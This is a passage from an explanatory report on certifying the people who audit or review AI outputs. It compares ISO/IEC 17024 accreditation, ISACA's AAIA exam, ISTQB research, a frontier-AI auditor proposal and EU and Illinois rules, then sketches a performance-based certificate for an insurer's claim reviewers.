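| Certification | Someone who meets the requirements of a scheme, usually including an exam | The person met the scheme's standard when assessed |
| Accreditation | An organisation that certifies people | An outside body has checked how the organisation runs its exams and makes its decisions |

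People who gain a certification also receive a document called a certificate, so an employer has to ask which kind a job applicant holds.

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people. Its third edition (ISO, 2026) defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. The scope of a certification is the job, role or function that the holder can perform competently. An exam may be written, oral, practical or observational, so a certifier can gain accreditation for a purely written exam. Accreditation therefore does not show that anyone has watched the holder do the job.

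It does show that the certifier follows sensible procedures. In a draft of the new edition, ISO (2025) required certifiers to base each scheme on a job analysis and to show that different versions of an exam are equally hard. The draft also barred people from deciding whether to certify a candidate they had trained or examined.

Certifiers are now moving to the new edition. IAS (2026), an accreditation body, has given them until 27 March 2029 to do so, and until then some valid accreditations will still be based on the 2012 edition.

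The new edition also adds rules for certifiers that use AI. Melconian (2026), in *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*, expects accreditors to ask for evidence of human oversight wherever AI helps to score answers or watch candidates. Melconian's company sells AI services to certifiers, so it has an interest in stressing these rules. Still, a certifier that uses AI to mark exams will need its own reviewers to check the output.

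### What ISACA's AI-audit exam covers

ISACA, a professional association for information technology (IT) auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certification in 2025. Candidates need an active auditing or accounting qualification. According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, this can be its own Certified Information Systems Auditor credential or any of eight others, such as Certified Internal Auditor, if the holder works in IT audit or advice. A claims handler with 20 years' experience but no such qualification could not become certified.

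The AAIA exam has 90 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and lasts 150 minutes, or 100 seconds per question. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives the weight of each domain.

| Domain | Weight | Approximate questions | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance and risk | 33% | 30 | Policies, privacy, regulations |
| AI operations | 46% | 41 | Data management, testing, supervision of AI, incident response |
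| AI auditing tools and techniques | 21% | 19 | Sampling, collecting evidence, writing reports |

Supervising AI systems, including their outputs and decisions, is one of seven topics in the operations domain. If all seven had equal weight, about six of the 90 questions would cover it. Candidates need a total score of 450 to pass, on a scale from 200 to 800. No domain has a separate minimum, so strong answers on other topics can make up for weak ones on supervision.

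ISACA's candidate guide lists the 23 tasks that the exam draws on, nearly all of which involve evaluating an organisation's policies, programmes or controls. The task closest to output review is evaluating an AI system's life cycle, including its inputs and outputs, for compliance and risk. A candidate might have to choose the best way to supervise a claims system, but would not have to review a claim.

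To keep the AAIA certification, holders must complete at least ten hours of education about AI each year and 30 over three years, according to ISACA's *How do I maintain my AAIA?*. They must also pay an annual fee, keep their original qualification active and follow a code of ethics. ISACA asks randomly chosen holders for evidence of their education, such as an attendance record.

ISACA bars holders from retaking the exam while they are certified, so they cannot use it to prove that their knowledge is current.

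Sources disagree about whether AAIA is accredited. The entry *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)* in O*NET OnLine, an American careers database, lists it as accredited by the American National Standards Institute. ISACA's 2025 guide names only four of ISACA's certifications as accredited, and AAIA is not among them. Employers that care about accreditation should check with the accreditation body.

### How other credentials compare

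The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers a broader credential, also based on a multiple-choice exam, for people who manage AI policy and risk. Other certifiers certify lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for the policies, responsibilities and records that an organisation uses to manage AI. One of them, TRECCERT, says its lead-auditor and lead-implementer schemes were the first for that standard to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17024.

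None of these credentials measures how many wrong outputs a person catches. The US test for people who read cervical smears, by contrast, is based on performance.

| | AAIA | US smear-reading test |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take it | Auditors and accountants with a qualifying credential | People who read smears |
| Form of test | 90 multiple-choice questions in 150 minutes | 10 slides in 2 hours |
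| Practical work | None | The whole test |
| Renewal | Ten hours of education a year | A new test every year |
| What a pass mainly shows | Knowledge of AI governance, operations and auditing | Correct decisions on a small sample of slides |

The smear test has weaknesses, but people who take it have to do the work itself. AAIA candidates don't have to audit a real AI system, so even for system auditors, the credential is more direct evidence of knowledge than of skill.

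That knowledge is still useful, because an auditor who understands sampling and evidence would not simply accept the insurer's assurance that its reviewers are accurate, and could ask for their scores on planted errors. ISACA can also revoke the certification of someone who breaks its code of ethics, which adds some accountability. An insurer could reasonably hire an AAIA holder to audit its review programme, but if the same person applied to review claims, they should take the entry examination like anyone else.

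### Evidence from software testing

Software testers have argued for years about whether a written exam can certify people who look for errors. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), founded in 2002, has issued more than 1.2 million certificates. In *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens*, Gəruslu, Keleş and Değirmenci (2026) collected testers' opinions of these certificates from 20 sources, including blogs, forums and surveys. They used ChatGPT to help find and sort the material.

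The researchers then asked four experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how accurate each claimed benefit was and how fair each criticism was. Two of the experts held several ISTQB certificates and two held none.

| Claim about ISTQB certificates | Average rating |
|---|---|
| They provide basic knowledge and a common vocabulary | 4.75 |
| They help people's careers | 4.5 |
| They make testing more structured and efficient | 3.0 |
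| The exams rely too much on memorising | 4.5 |
| They do not properly measure testing skill | 4.25 |
| People gain little skill from them | 3.25 |

The experts agreed most strongly that the certificates teach a common language, and largely agreed that the certificates do not measure skill. A common language would help claims reviewers too, because an insurer cannot accurately count misapplied exclusions if half its reviewers record them as calculation errors.

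Four people's ratings are weak evidence of how well certified testers do their jobs, and they cannot show whether certified testers find more bugs than other testers do. A survey by ISTQB itself, in which 83% of certified testers said they had become more systematic, cannot show this either, because people who have paid and studied for a certificate have reason to believe it helped.

Gəruslu and colleagues recommend adding practical tasks, such as finding defects, to the exams. ISTQB has already endorsed a separate certification, A4Q's Practical Tester, that aims to test practical skills. ISTQB also has a certificate in using generative AI for software testing, which covers how to evaluate AI output. That topic is closer to output review than most of what AAIA covers, but including it in a syllabus doesn't measure what share of errors a certificate holder catches.

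### A proposal to accredit auditors of frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new credential programme, with several levels, for people who would audit the companies building the most capable AI models. The first level would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or evaluating what a model can do.

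Organisations could also gain accreditation based on their qualified staff and their systems for checking quality. People without credentials could still do limited work, such as technical analysis, which would let them gain experience. The proposal calls the whole programme "accreditation", although under ISO/IEC 17024 the part that assesses individuals would be called certification.

Brundage and colleagues also want an independent body that would oversee auditors and could revoke their credentials. They suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat some audits. This would test performance, which a written exam cannot do in the same way. But two auditors can agree and both be wrong, so the overseer would also need some cases with known faults, such as mock company records that leave out a failed safety test.

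The proposal has more than 40 authors, some of whom work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from greater demand for audits. It also reports no trial, so it offers no evidence that people with these credentials would audit better.

Research on AI auditing often leaves unclear who should do the work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents about audits that go beyond a single model to examine how the parts of an AI system interact with each other and their surroundings. Over half did not specify an auditor's role, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Many that did mention an auditor did not indicate what skills or qualifications the auditor needed.

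Only four of the 58 documents (6.9%) assessed whether anyone had clear authority to oversee the system and make decisions. An audit that skips this could approve the insurer's AI without checking whether reviewers are allowed to reject its drafts, which measuring the AI's accuracy alone would not reveal.

These figures represent published research better than professional practice. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases, left out ISO standards, and finished searching in 2024, before AAIA existed. About two thirds of the documents proposed an audit method without applying an existing one.

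### What the law requires

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Under Article 14, the system's design must allow these people to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its outputs.

These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. Under the amended timetable, they start in December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Melconian gives the same date for AI in examinations. The list includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance. It does not appear to include drafting decisions on a claim for a damaged kitchen floor, so the home insurer in the running example might not have these duties even if it operated in the EU.

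The Act does not say how to measure "necessary" competence, so one employer might accept a two-hour course while another might require the kind of entry examination described earlier. The Act also gives little guidance on who should carry out audits, where in a system auditors should look or what they should assess, according to Davis and colleagues.

Illinois SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to have independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law does not address people who review AI outputs, and its audits cover the companies that develop the models, not companies that use them, such as an insurer drafting letters.

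Neither law sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for people who check outputs, or requires that they be tested on known errors. An insurer that wants evidence of its reviewers' skill still has to collect that evidence after meeting every legal requirement.

### A credential for output reviewers

Nobody has tested a credential based on how well people review AI outputs, but the insurer could build one from the tests it already runs. The certificate should state exactly what the reviewer has shown they can do. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 17024 required a certificate to give the holder's name, the certifier, the scope, any limits and the expiry date. This invented example also includes the reviewer's results.

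| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Reviews AI-drafted decisions on home-insurance claims of up to £25,000 |
| AI system | Drafting model 3.1 with the February 2026 instructions |
| Limits | Must send suspected fraud, injury and hardship cases to a specialist |
| Errors caught in the examination | 62 of 81 (77%; true rate plausibly 66% to 84%) |
| Sound drafts flagged | 8 of 81 (10%; true rate plausibly 5% to 18%) |
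| Valid | 1 June 2026 to 31 May 2027, unless the AI system changes |

The figures make the certificate harder to misread. This reviewer missed almost a quarter of the errors, but a manager who saw only "certified AI reviewer" might assume the holder catches nearly everything.

A certificate this specific is of little use to a reviewer who changes employer, whereas testers value ISTQB certificates partly because employers in many countries recognise them. A compromise could build on the levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. An industry body could certify people in reviewing home-insurance claims, using cases from several insurers, and each insurer could add an endorsement for its own policies and AI system. A reviewer who moved to another insurer would keep the certificate and need only the new insurer's endorsement.

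#### Renewal and changes to the AI system

Renewal should depend mainly on how well the reviewer has worked during the year. Ten planted errors a week are enough to estimate a catch rate of about 70% to within four percentage points over that period, while two a week give a margin of about nine points. The insurer could renew the certificates of reviewers who are clearly above the minimum and have taken part in its blind tests, and give the others an equivalent version of the entry examination.

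This would provide better evidence than ten hours of education, and most reviewers would not need another two-day exam. A year is only a starting point for how long a certification should last. Under the 2025 draft of the standard, certifiers were to consider the harm an incompetent person could do and how fast the technology is changing when setting this period. Both are reasons to make it shorter than for a low-risk job where the technology changes slowly.

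A new AI model is a harder problem because it may make different mistakes. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and the same reasoning applies to reviewers. But if the insurer changed its model four times a year and fully retested every reviewer each time, each would spend eight working days a year on exams.

The insurer could first test each of the 20 reviewers on ten wrong and ten sound drafts from the new model, with different cases for each person. This would take each reviewer 100 minutes and give the team's catch rate to within about six percentage points. If the rate has held up, the insurer can extend everyone's certificate to the new model. If it has clearly fallen, reviewers should practise on the new errors and then take an equivalent form of the examination. A good team average can hide one person who has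 struggled with the change, so the insurer should watch individual scores on planted errors over the following months.

#### Suspension and appeal

The rules for losing a certificate should be clear before anyone receives one.

| What happens | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's score on planted errors stays low for six months, and they then fail an equivalent form of the examination | Suspended until they pass |
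| The reviewer catches enough wrongful payments but too few wrongful refusals | Limited to drafts that propose a payment, until they pass a test on refusals |
| The reviewer checks fewer than 200 drafts in a quarter | Suspended until they complete the checks for people returning to work |
| The reviewer shares examination cases with candidates | Withdrawn |

Limiting someone's scope is often fairer than suspending them, and it works here because the insurer can see whether a draft proposes a payment or a refusal before assigning it. The limit should not become permanent by default, or the insurer may have too few people who can check refusals.

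Reviewers need a way to challenge these decisions, because a reference answer can be wrong. ISACA lets candidates who fail its exam pay $75 for a rescore, but does not give results for individual questions. A reviewer whose job is at stake should be able to see the disputed cases under supervision and argue that the reference answer is wrong. An expert who did not train or examine the reviewer should decide the appeal. If the expert changes an answer, the insurer should rescore everyone who had that case. The insurer should also remove from the examination any case it has shown to a reviewer during an appeal.

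The insurer has a conflict of interest if it runs all this itself, because it trains the reviewers, needs enough of them to handle its claims, and saves money if they pass quickly. The 2025 draft treated training and certifying people within one organisation as a threat to impartiality, though it allowed this with safeguards. A small insurer could have its quality team decide who passes and ask an outside expert to recheck a sample of passes and failures.

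A company with 20 reviewers may not need formal certification. ISO accepts that other forms of qualification are sometimes more appropriate, and accreditation would be a heavy burden for a company that size. An internal authorisation with the same tests, expiry date and right of appeal would provide the same evidence of skill. Formal certification becomes more useful when other employers, regulators or claimants need to rely on the result.
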